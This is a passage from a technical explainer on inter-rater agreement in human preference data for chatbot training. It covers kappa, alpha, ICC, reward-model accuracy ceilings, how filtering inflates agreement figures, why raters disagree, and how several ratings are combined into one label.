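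*HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes a dataset of scored chatbot replies, used this version of weighted kappa because its scores were ordered and because few of its roughly 1,000 raters had judged many of the same replies. However, squared penalties can understate disagreement in graded comparisons. If one rater finds reply A slightly better and another finds reply B slightly better, they have chosen opposite replies, but weighted kappa counts this as a small disagreement.

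Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, including when some ratings are missing, so it suits crowdworkers who each judge a different handful of replies:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same reply. D_e is the average disagreement between ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher decides what counts as disagreement: any difference at all for categories, or the size of the gap for a scale. Alpha is as sensitive to rare labels as kappa is, and comes to 0.32 for the mostly warm set. (Fleiss's kappa, another common measure, is similar to alpha but needs unordered categories and the same number of ratings for every item.)

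The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It estimates reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between replies. There are several versions, and *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gives the formulas for a fixed panel of raters who all score the same items. In general form, for k raters, they are:

ICC(3,1) = (MS_I − MS_E) / (MS_I + (k − 1) × MS_E)

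ICC(3,k) = (MS_I − MS_E) / MS_I

MS_I measures how much the items' average scores differ. MS_E measures the variation that remains after accounting for differences between items and in each rater's overall strictness. The first formula gives the reliability of one rater's scores, and the second gives the reliability of the panel's average. Both ignore constant differences in strictness. If one rater scores every reply two points above another, the ICC is still 1. A second version, ICC(2), counts such differences as error.

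ICC(1) is for studies in which a different random group judges each item, so strict raters can't be separated from weak items. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) had people judge emotional scenarios this way, and averaging about 3.7 ratings per scenario gave a reliability of 0.441. The standard formula for averages, solved for a single rating, implies a reliability of only about 0.18. A paper that reports an ICC should therefore state whether it describes one rater or an average. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), for example, called reliability "modest" for single ratings (0.49 to 0.55) and "acceptable" for averages of the same ratings.

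An ordinary correlation is a poor substitute for any of these measures. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) describes a study in which three raters scored emotional writing by eight systems. Each pair of raters' scores correlated at 0.17 or 0.18, which the researchers at first described as low but positive agreement. But correlation ignores differences in how generously raters score, and these raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Alpha was 0.014, barely above chance, while ICC(2) was 0.116 for one rater and 0.282 for the average of three. For one pair of raters alpha was −0.109, so they agreed less than chance would predict.

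A developer who only wants to know which reply is warmer can reasonably ignore differences in how generously raters score, and use comparisons or ICC(3). That would not have solved the problem in this study, because the raters also differed so much in which systems they favoured that the researchers could not say which system a new group of raters would prefer.

### The best score a reward model could get

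Even a perfect reward model would sometimes be wrong about which of two replies a new rater will choose, because people from the same pool choose differently. Its lowest possible error rate depends on *a*, the share of comparisons on which two raters agree.

For each comparison, let p be the share of the pool that prefers the more popular reply, so p is at least one half.

1. The best possible model always picks the popular reply, and it is right with probability p.
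2. Two raters agree if both pick the popular reply or both pick the other one. The probability is p² + (1 − p)².
3. Let d be the popular reply's lead, which is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. It lies between 0 and 1. In terms of d, the model is right with probability (1 + d)/2 and two raters agree with probability (1 + d²)/2.
4. Over all comparisons, a is the average of (1 + d²)/2. The average of d² is therefore 2a − 1.
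5. Squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger, so the average of d is at least 2a − 1. A variance can't be negative, so the average of d is at most the square root of the average of d², which is √(2a − 1).

Putting these limits into the model's formula gives:

a ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

When two raters agree 73% of the time, the ceiling on how often a model can match a randomly chosen rater lies between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if raters all agree on 46% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest. It is 84% if they split 84 to 16 on every comparison. The agreement figure is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from it which is closer to the truth.

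Researchers sometimes treat the agreement rate as the highest accuracy a model can reach. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports and agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers called this a practical upper bound. Since their model reached 65.7%, they concluded that most of its remaining errors came from ambiguous pairs rather than weakness in the model. But by the formula, the upper bound could be as high as 83%, which would leave the model 17 points short. A model can do better than a typical rater because it can always choose the option most raters prefer, while a rater is sometimes in the minority.

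*TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, did make this correction, for judgements with three possible answers. The researchers assumed that every item is equally hard, which corresponds to the top of the range. From 71.7% agreement between pairs of annotators, they calculated that a typical annotator gave the right answer 83.9% of the time. To check the assumption, they predicted how often all three annotators would agree, and the prediction closely matched the actual 59%. This match is weak support for the assumption, because with three annotators per item, the share of unanimous verdicts depends almost entirely on how often pairs agree, whether or not the items are equally hard.

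Larger panels can narrow the range, because they show how many comparisons are close and how many are lopsided, but the resulting figures can still mislead. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of graphic design preferences with five ratings per pair, gives a ceiling of 0.741, which is the average share of the panel that voted with the majority. Each rater's own vote helps form that majority, which inflates the figure. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69 on average, so 0.741 is closer to chance than it looks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024), which also estimates ceilings by comparing individuals with the group, warns that these are only estimates and that a model may exceed them.

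The derivation assumes that the new rater comes from the same pool, has to choose one of the replies, and is unknown to the model. The ceiling can be higher if the test label is a majority vote of three raters. If every comparison split the pool 84 to 16, the more popular reply would win 93% of such votes.

Ceilings of this kind may explain some disappointing results on subjective questions. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on creative and everyday requests from a public comparison site. The best model was right 68% to 69% of the time, compared with 84% on a standard test for reward models. Two annotators read 50 of the pairs of replies and found both replies acceptable in over 92% of cases. But each pair had a preference from only one user, so we can't measure agreement, calculate a ceiling or tell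 how close the model came to it.

### What published datasets report

Many developers don't publish an agreement figure. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no such figure in the methods sections of most major papers on preference training. The figures that are published often measure different things.

The oldest figures are simple percentages. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters chose the better of two summaries. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which describes Anthropic's early data, reports how often crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers, not with one another. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports agreement on a single question that combined helpfulness with safety and on separate questions about each.

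More recent papers often use weighted kappa. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculated it for all the ratings in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including ratings left out of the published HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added direct comparisons to HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected a larger set of over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) built a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects.

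| Source | What raters judged | Whose agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Better of two summaries | Raters with one another | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Ranking of several replies | Contractors who supplied the training data; a separate group | 72.6%; 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | More helpful, or more harmful, of two replies | Crowdworkers with researchers | About 63% |
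| *Safe RLHF* | Both qualities at once; helpfulness; safety | Crowdworkers with one another | 61.7%; 69.0%; 66.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues (MultiPref) | Better of two replies, and by how much | Four raters per pair, unfiltered | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues (HelpSteer2) | Gap between two helpfulness scores | Three to five raters per pair, unfiltered | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
| Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer2-Preference) | Better of two replies, and by how much | Three to five raters per pair | Weighted kappa 0.489 before filtering, 0.878 after |
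| Wang and colleagues (HelpSteer3-Preference) | Better of two replies, and by how much | The three closest of three to five raters | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
| Jin and colleagues (Omni-Reward) | Better of two outputs by a written criterion | Three doctoral students | Alpha 0.701 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Better of two research reports | Three experts per pair | 71.4%; Fleiss's kappa 0.428 |

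Converting the percentages by the 2a − 1 rule makes them easier to compare with the kappas. For the research reports, the rule gives 0.428, which matches the Fleiss's kappa the researchers calculated. InstructGPT's 72.6% becomes about 0.45 and Anthropic's 63% about 0.26. Anthropic's researchers, who called their own figure poor, had chosen crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their conversations and had not filtered them by agreement. Screening for judgement doesn't guarantee higher agreement. In the InstructGPT study, the separate group that had not taken the screening test agreed more often than the contractors who had passed it.

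None of these rows measures agreement about tone alone, and the figures for general quality may overstate agreement about tone. For the research reports, kappa was higher on law and regulation (0.503) and science and technology (0.476) than on daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348).

Agreement also depends on which pairs a researcher chooses. The researchers who worked on summaries agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model, and about 80% of the time when one came from a weaker model and the other from a person. Discussing the comparisons raised agreement to about 95%, but their judgements were then no longer independent. A developer could therefore accurately report 65%, 80% or 95% for the same people.

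### How filtering flatters the figure

The table's two highest kappas, 0.878 and 0.890, were measured after the researchers had removed much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues published the agreement at each stage for HelpSteer2-Preference. Raters chose from six options, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (+3), with no option for a tie. Weighted kappa for the raw answers was 0.489.

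The researchers then raised kappa in two steps by discarding data, without any rater becoming more consistent. First, they kept only the three answers closest to one another for each pair of replies, and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart. For example, if four raters answered −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three were −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they dropped the pair. Kappa rose to 0.843. They then dropped the pairs whose average rounded to zero, about 22%, and kappa reached 0.878.

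Suppose five people each toss a coin to decide whether a reply is warm. At least three of them must get the same answer, so a researcher who kept only the three closest answers would always report 100% agreement.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* used much the same procedure, and Wang and colleagues list it among the reasons for their high agreement, along with strict recruitment and quality control. Review can also raise agreement. In *HelpSteer2*, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after a contractor put every rating through at least two human reviews. Some of that gain probably came from correcting mistakes, but reviewers who apply a common standard also make ratings more alike even where the original raters differed in taste.

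For Omni-Reward, three doctoral students wrote the criteria, such as whether a poem sets its scene vividly, and then judged which output met each criterion better. Jin and colleagues removed 23% of the samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the students could not reach a consensus. They report an alpha of 0.701 and call it substantial agreement, but they don't say whether they calculated it before or after removing the disputed samples.

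If 0.701 describes only the samples that remained, and the students had agreed no better than chance on the disputed ones, alpha for all the samples with usable criteria would have been about 0.56. That would still be respectable for a subjective task, but the test would be harder because it included the disputed samples.

Filtering can be a sensible way to make labels, but the filtered figure measures how consistent the remaining labels are, not how far people agree about chatbot replies in general. A developer who used 0.89 to calculate the ceiling would expect too much of a reward model, because users will still send the kinds of requests on which raters disagreed.

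### What counts as good agreement

Many papers interpret their agreement figures using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. It calls a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", one from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Krippendorff is stricter, asking for an alpha of at least 0.80 and accepting 0.67 for tentative conclusions. By his standard, the 0.701 that Omni-Reward calls "substantial" is barely enough for tentative conclusions. *Graph2Counsel* describes an alpha of about 0.70 as "moderate-to-good".

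The labels would be doubtful even if everyone used the same ones. The two raters in the worked example had "fair" agreement on the mostly warm set and "substantial" agreement on the mixed set, although they disagreed equally often on both. Researchers also apply similar labels to measures that treat differences in raters' generosity differently, so an ICC(3) of 0.65 and an alpha of 0.65 don't show the same level of agreement.

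A cut-off is easier to defend when it reflects what the ratings are for. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026) uses a scale on which an ICC from 0.60 to 0.74 is "good" and anything from 0.75 is "excellent". It also notes that, by convention, measures meant to inform clinical decisions should exceed 0.75, and that some of its own do not. A clinician may have to act on a single score for one patient, whereas a developer who trains a reward model on many thousands of comparisons can tolerate more noise in each one, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction.

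Kumar and colleagues avoid fixed cut-offs and use the experts' agreement on each question as the benchmark for everyone else, which makes sense because some questions are harder. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. In the seven sets of texts with the lowest agreement, human coders agreed with one another at an average alpha of 0.28, while all but one of the language models agreed with them at 0.29 to 0.44. Both the people and the models would fail under Krippendorff's rule, but most of the models would pass if human agreement were the benchmark.

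But that benchmark shows only whether a cheaper rater can replace an expensive one. If the experts agree with each other at only 0.28, a model that matches them will produce labels about as noisy as theirs, and the developer still has to decide whether such labels are worth training on.

Another possible benchmark is how often people agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two chatbot answers they would rather receive, and ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 repeated comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it only slightly better. The sample is tiny and the choices were about overall preference, so these percentages may not apply to warmth. Still, if two different raters had agreed on 68% of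 those comparisons, it would be odd to call them unreliable for falling short of 80%, since people agreed with their own earlier choices no more often.

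## Finding out why raters disagree

An agreement figure measures how often raters disagree, but not why. If two raters choose different replies to the grant applicant, a developer can't tell from their clicks whether one made a mistake or they want different things from a chatbot. Disagreement has at least five possible causes, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | How it could happen | What the developer should do |
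|---|---|---|
| A slip | A rater skims the gentle reply and misses the sentence of sympathy | Correct the label |
| An unclear question | One rater takes "warmer" to mean friendlier, and another takes it to mean more sincere | Reword the question |
| An underspecified prompt | The message doesn't show whether the applicant wants comfort or has ten minutes to save her application | Add context |
| No settled preference | A rater finds the replies equally good, picks one because the form requires it, and would pick the other tomorrow | Discount the answer |
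| A lasting difference of taste | One rater always likes sympathy before advice, and another always finds it cloying from a machine | Preserve both answers |

If a developer mistakes differences in taste for rating errors, correcting them will remove a minority's opinions from the data. Treating errors as differences in taste will leave in ratings that don't reflect anyone's opinion.

### Causes that show in the replies

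Zhang and colleagues looked for causes of disagreement by reading the replies. They took pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 on which raters had preferred opposite replies, and excluded those where no rater had more than a slight preference. This left 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They drew up a list of causes from 100 of these pairs in each dataset, then three of them labelled 50 new pairs from each.

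The list has ten causes in four groups. One disagreement can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Group | What the raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Which valid reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
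| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Saying that the task is beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a reply | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply took 356 words to answer and the other took 53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and not from raters' errors. (The "errors" in the table are the chatbot's mistakes, which one rater may notice and another may miss.)

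The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. The researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the raters, and they agreed with one another only moderately about what the causes were, with a kappa of about 0.58 in each dataset. Each rater also judged each pair only once, so although the two people in the necklace example may have disagreed about length, we can't tell whether either would make the same choice a week later. The list of causes omits misclicks and misread questions because they don't show in the replies. It also has no entry for tone, though a disagreement about a gentle and a brisk reply would presumably count as one of style.

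### Reducing noise without removing opinion

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, call disagreement noise when it hides an item's true label, and signal when it comes from raters' own beliefs and experiences. They argue that the mix depends on the task, and they borrow a three-part scale from research on media content:

- Manifest content is visible on the surface, like the number of times a name appears in a document. Disagreement means that somebody made a mistake. Whether a reply mentions the applicant's disappointment comes close to this.
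- Latent pattern content is something that guidelines can define well but not perfectly, like what an ambiguous photograph shows. How much concern a reply expresses probably belongs here.
- Latent projective content requires people to draw on their own background, as when they identify sexist language. Whether a reply expresses the right amount of concern is a question of this kind, and its answers should differ.

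Answers to a projective question still contain some noise, and most of Kraus and Kroll's advice is about reducing it before the main task starts. They recommend running a small pilot, then checking whether a clearer task would have prevented the disagreements. Raters should practise, work in short sessions and all use the same tools. They should also resemble the product's users, and a task likely to divide people needs more raters.

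Kraus and Kroll warn against writing ever more rules to raise agreement. They retell a story about UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by violence. The researchers achieved high agreement, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Similarly, if a warmth guide awarded a point for every "I'm sorry", raters could agree perfectly that an apologetic form letter from a bank is warm.

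Kraus and Kroll's own case study shows how easily researchers can lose the signal they set out to keep. They were choosing between two filters meant to stop controversial questions from reaching a workplace chatbot. They showed 80 people ten questions each, from a set of 50 that only the stricter filter had flagged, and asked whether the questions called for subjective or value-based answers. Agreement was low, with an alpha of 0.21. They averaged the answers to each question, found that most averages leaned towards yes, and chose the stricter filter. But someone who considers a question subjective may still want the chatbot to answer it.

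### When there may be no preference to find

In a 2026 position paper, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of survey research to question whether raters have preferences at all. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to be answering out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference only when asked for it, so they may choose A over B and then give B the higher score.

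Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' answers into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the answer | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | The rater scores the same item very differently on another day | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement built on whatever stood out at the time | The score changes when only the wording does | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
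| Measurement artefact | Inattention or confusion about the task | The score makes no sense, or depends on the order of the items | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | The answer survives changes of time, wording and order, and fits the rater's other answers | Train on it and keep differences between raters |

The researchers place these types on a continuum and don't want to discard everything unstable. They accept that a rater who chooses the gentle reply in 75% of contexts can have a weak preference worth training on. The table has no row for underspecified prompts, but they could easily produce constructed preferences, since a rater may imagine the applicant in tears on Monday and in a hurry on Tuesday.

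The checks for time, wording and order each compare two answers that should be the same. A fourth check tests whether a rater takes a coherent position across different items about the same value. All four can miss a misread question. Ghafouri and colleagues use the word "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. A rater who always reads "warm" as "polite" would also pass every check while rating the wrong quality. A developer would have to interview raters or test whether some groups answer a particular question unusually to find such a rater.

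### The same reply on different occasions

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether people's scores changed over time in PRISM, where people had scored replies in their own chats out of 100. Of 683 pairs of scores that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges, 136 (19.9%) differed by at least 15 points, which the researchers counted as inconsistent.

This overstates the problem, because the replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 flagged pairs. In the others, people had given different scores to different replies, as raters are supposed to do. The researchers then kept only the pairs whose replies were identical and came from the same model, which left 44. They sorted these by hand into 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one genuine but unsettled preference.

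In the most striking example of a non-attitude, a rater saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a case of constructed preference, a rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive. In one artefact, a rater gave scores of 1 and 47 on different occasions to a reply that only repeated the user's question. The rater probably hadn't read it properly when giving it 47.

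The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also sorted the cases partly by content. They reasoned that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes.

For tone, that reasoning is doubtful, since a greeting contains little except tone. One rater gave 100 and then 50 to a reply that began "You're welcome! I'm happy I could provide some useful tips". Some people enjoy such cheerfulness and others can't stand it. The researchers matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but not the rest of the conversation, so the same line could have been pleasant after good advice and irritating after bad advice. A developer should still distrust a score that swings from 10 to 100, but the swing doesn't prove that the rater has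 no views on friendliness.

### The same request in different words

The test of wording used a dataset about harm rather than warmth. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to score 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be. The participants did not rate any chatbot replies. The researchers chose mostly borderline requests because they wanted to study disagreement.

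Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar requests in this dataset. They judged three pairs to be the same request in different words, and 16.7% of raters' paired scores for these differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for instructions on overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version. In the other four pairs, one request was worse by the researchers' criteria, and raters scored the milder one more than 15 points higher 7.9% of the time.

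A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and raters may reasonably have disagreed with those decisions. On average they scored one of the reactor requests 14.9 points below the other, perhaps because it mentioned maximising power output, which sounds more like an engineering goal. The effect also depended heavily on the subject. Scores differed by over 30 points in 24.2% of cases for the reactor pair, but in only 5% for a pair of harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied.

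### What happened when inconsistent raters left

The paper's abstract states that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. Both figures come from PluriHarms, and "inconsistent" has a new meaning here. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and each theme with at least five requests:

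inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random sets of the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to requests on the same theme, while a ratio of about 1 means her scores varied as much within a theme as across all the requests.

Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.19 points higher than the rest. The panel's average lies about midway between the two halves, so dropping the inconsistent, lower-scoring half would raise it by roughly 6.6 points.

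The 18.6% is harder to trace. In the appendix, the researchers describe repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and counting it as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with draws from the whole panel, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only consistent raters, and for 11 when they drew only inconsistent ones. Adding the two gives 18.7%, so the 18.6% may combine both comparisons, which would overstate the effect of filtering. The dataset also contains unusually many close calls, so ordinary data would probably produce fewer changed verdicts.

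### Could the filter remove a viewpoint?

Raters with higher average inconsistency ratios tended to give lower harm scores (a correlation of −0.65), so the filter removed mostly permissive raters. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable ratings bias the results towards leniency. But the ratio never compares two scores for the same request, so it can't show whether a rater is unstable or is responding to differences between requests.

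In PluriHarms, the requests within a theme range by design from innocent to dangerous. A rater who regards the whole subject as off limits might score every request around 90, while another who judges each request separately might give 10, 40 and 90. The second rater's scores vary more within the theme, so she gets a higher ratio, even if she would give exactly the same scores next week.

The same thing could happen with warmth. Suppose a developer groups all replies to bereaved users together. One rater wants as much sympathy as possible in every reply. Another wants it for the user who writes about missing his father, but not for the one who asks how to close his father's bank account. The second rater's warmth scores would vary more, and a filter based on the ratio might remove her. The developer would then train the chatbot on the ratings of people who want sympathy in every reply.

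Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' age, gender, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. The filter therefore probably wouldn't remove a whole demographic group. But people of the same age and politics can still want different things from a chatbot, so the filter may remove one side of a disagreement and still leave a demographically balanced panel. Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores, but that traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in those scores, or 6.9% once the researchers allowed for combinations of traits.

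A safer filter would use repeated ratings of identical items. Before dropping anyone, the developer should compare the average scores of the raters who would be dropped with those of the raters who would stay. If one group tends to score higher than the other, retesting the raters it planned to drop, or giving their scores less weight, would be better than removing them.

### Objections to the diagnosis

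Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that statistical models for unreliable raters already exist, such as those that estimate a separate error rate for each person. But they argue that the four types of answer need different treatment, not just different amounts of trust. This seems right for misread questions, because no adjustment to the data can recover an answer to a question that the rater never considered. They also argue that ordinary noise models handle errors that lean towards leniency poorly, but that argument depends on the doubtful ratio.

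The researchers also respond to the objection that current methods work well enough because errors average out over many ratings. They point out that systematic errors don't average out. They have not shown that these errors make a trained model worse, and they acknowledge that this is an open question, as is how common the problem is outside the datasets they studied.

Carelessness might also explain much of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and varies with the wording and type of content. The second point is weak because carelessness can vary with content too. People presumably skim greetings more than questions about politics.

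They estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-rating job at $0.50 a rating would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They also consider whether human feedback will matter less as developers turn to automatic checkers and synthetic data. They call this possible but expect people to keep deciding what counts as acceptable or helpful.

### Telling wavering from taste

Bradley-Terry scores can't distinguish a settled minority taste from general indecision, but repeated items can. Let q be the chance that a particular rater picks the gentle reply on any one occasion. She gives the same answer twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². Averaging this over all raters gives their self-agreement. Two different raters, picked at random, agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², where m is the average of q. Subtracting one from the other gives:

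self-agreement − agreement between raters = 2 × (variance of q across raters)

The gap between self-agreement and agreement between raters is zero if every rater has the same chance of picking a given reply, and it grows as raters' consistent preferences diverge. If 73% of raters always choose the gentle reply and 27% never do, self-agreement is 100% and agreement between raters is about 61%. If every rater picks the gentle reply 73% of the time, both figures are about 61%.

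The calculation assumes that raters don't remember their earlier answers. If they do, self-agreement rises and the calculation attributes too much of the disagreement to taste. It also counts slips as wavering, and counts a rater who misreads the question the same way every time as having a different taste.

### A checking procedure

A developer can add the following checks to an ordinary rating job. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest the proportions in the first and third steps as starting points.

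1. Repeat some items. Between 5% and 8% of each rater's items should come back later, after at least 20 others and preferably in another session. On a five-point warmth scale, a change of one point is normal and a change of three is a warning. The researchers recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that is too few for fine distinctions. Someone who is truly consistent 80% of the time will often repeat her answer on as few as 13 or as many as 19 of 20 items. It also helps to spread the repeats over the whole job, because raters may change as they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged distressing work could shift people's preferences, though this is still a hypothesis.

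2. Swap the order. Half of the repeated comparisons should show the two replies in reverse. If raters change their minds more often on these than on the repeats in the original order, position is influencing them. The developer should then randomise the order throughout.

3. Reword the question for 10% to 15% of items. "How warm is this reply?" and "How much warmth does this reply express?" should get nearly the same answers. "Would this reply make her feel cared for?" is a different question, so a different answer to it proves nothing. If many raters change their answers between equivalent versions, the developer should fix the question before blaming the raters.

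4. Allow "no preference", and keep it separate from "equally warm" and "I can't tell without knowing more". "Equally warm" is a real judgement of the replies, while "I can't tell" suggests that the prompt needs more context. Raters shouldn't lose pay for choosing any of these, or they will go back to guessing.

5. Ask for reasons on a sample of disagreements, ideally soon after the rating. "I thought she'd want to act quickly" reveals a missing fact about the user, and the developer can supply it and ask again. "I don't like being comforted by software" sounds like taste, especially if the rater's repeated answers agree. Reasons can mislead, however, because people don't always know what they chose. In an experiment that Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions*, researchers secretly swapped people's preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. A stated reason is therefore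 a good clue to what to test next, but it shouldn't be enough on its own to change a label or dismiss a rater.

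## Combining several ratings into one label

Suppose five raters compare the two replies to the grant applicant, and three prefer the gentle one. A developer who wants to train on this pair has to turn the vote into a label, and the label depends on the rule:

| Rule | Label for a 3–2 vote |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The gentle reply is better |
| Unanimous items only | None, because the developer drops the pair |
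| Averaging | Depends on how strongly each rater preferred a reply |
| Weighting raters by estimated accuracy | Either reply, depending on who voted for it |
| Soft label | 60% for the gentle reply, 40% for the brisk one |

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats this choice as a problem in social choice, the theory of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. If raters are all measuring the same quality, the best rule is the one that removes the most error. If they are expressing different preferences, as voters do, the developer also has to consider what happens to those who are outvoted.

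### Majority vote

Majority vote is the simplest rule. It needs no information about the raters and removes some noise. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites a figure from the dataset behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where using the most common answer of three raters could raise agreement from 72% to 77%.

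How much a vote helps depends on how divided people are. Suppose 60% of the rater population prefers reply A, and a developer draws five raters at random. The panel chooses B if at least three of them prefer it:

P(panel chooses B) = P(3 votes) + P(4 votes) + P(5 votes) = 23.0% + 7.7% + 1.0% ≈ 32%

If 60% of a population prefers response A to response B, a majority vote of five randomly chosen raters will choose B almost a third of the time. Two such panels will disagree with each other 43% of the time. If 80% of the population prefers A, a panel of five will choose B only 6% of the time.

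| Population preferring A | One rater chooses B | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 15% |
| 70% | 30% | 22% | 16% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 10% | 6% | Under 0.1% |

Going from one rater to five at least halves the error when the population is split 80 to 20, but hardly helps when it is split 60 to 40. A developer would need about 65 raters per pair to reduce the error to 5% for a 60–40 split. Most preference datasets have between one and five raters per pair.

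Majority labels also exaggerate preferences. When people split 60 to 40 between two replies, a panel of five chooses the more popular one 68% of the time, so a model trained on many such labels would learn a 68% preference. In Bradley-Terry scores, the gap between the replies would be 0.77 instead of 0.41. For pairs that split people 80 to 20, the model would learn a 94% preference, and the gap would again be about twice as large as it should be. Larger panels pick the more popular reply more often but exaggerate its lead even more.

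*A General Model for Aggregating Annotations Across Simple, Complex, and Multi-Object Annotation* (2023) points out that majority voting also needs a small number of possible answers, because otherwise the raters might all give different ones. Three raters who score a reply's warmth as 2, 3 and 5 have no majority, and if the developer breaks the tie at random, the label is just one rater's opinion.

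### Keeping only the unanimous items

A developer who distrusts close votes can keep only the pairs on which every rater agreed. Five raters will be unanimous on about 77% of pairs that split the population 95 to 5, 33% of those that split it 80 to 20, and 9% of those that split it 60 to 40. The remaining labels are more reliable, but they come mostly from easy pairs.

An easy pair for tone might be a kind reply and a rude one. A chatbot trained on such pairs should learn not to insult the grant applicant, but it would learn little about whether to comfort her before giving advice.

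In a 2023 experiment, Gooding and Mansoor tested how the mix of easy and hard pairs affects a reward model. The experiment concerned summaries, but it is useful because they kept the size of the training set constant. They began with 64,832 human judgements of summaries of Reddit posts and selected the comparisons that more than one person had judged. In one comparison, 22 people split 11 to 11 over two summaries of a question about a road trip, while in another, all 22 preferred the same summary of a post about dating a married man.

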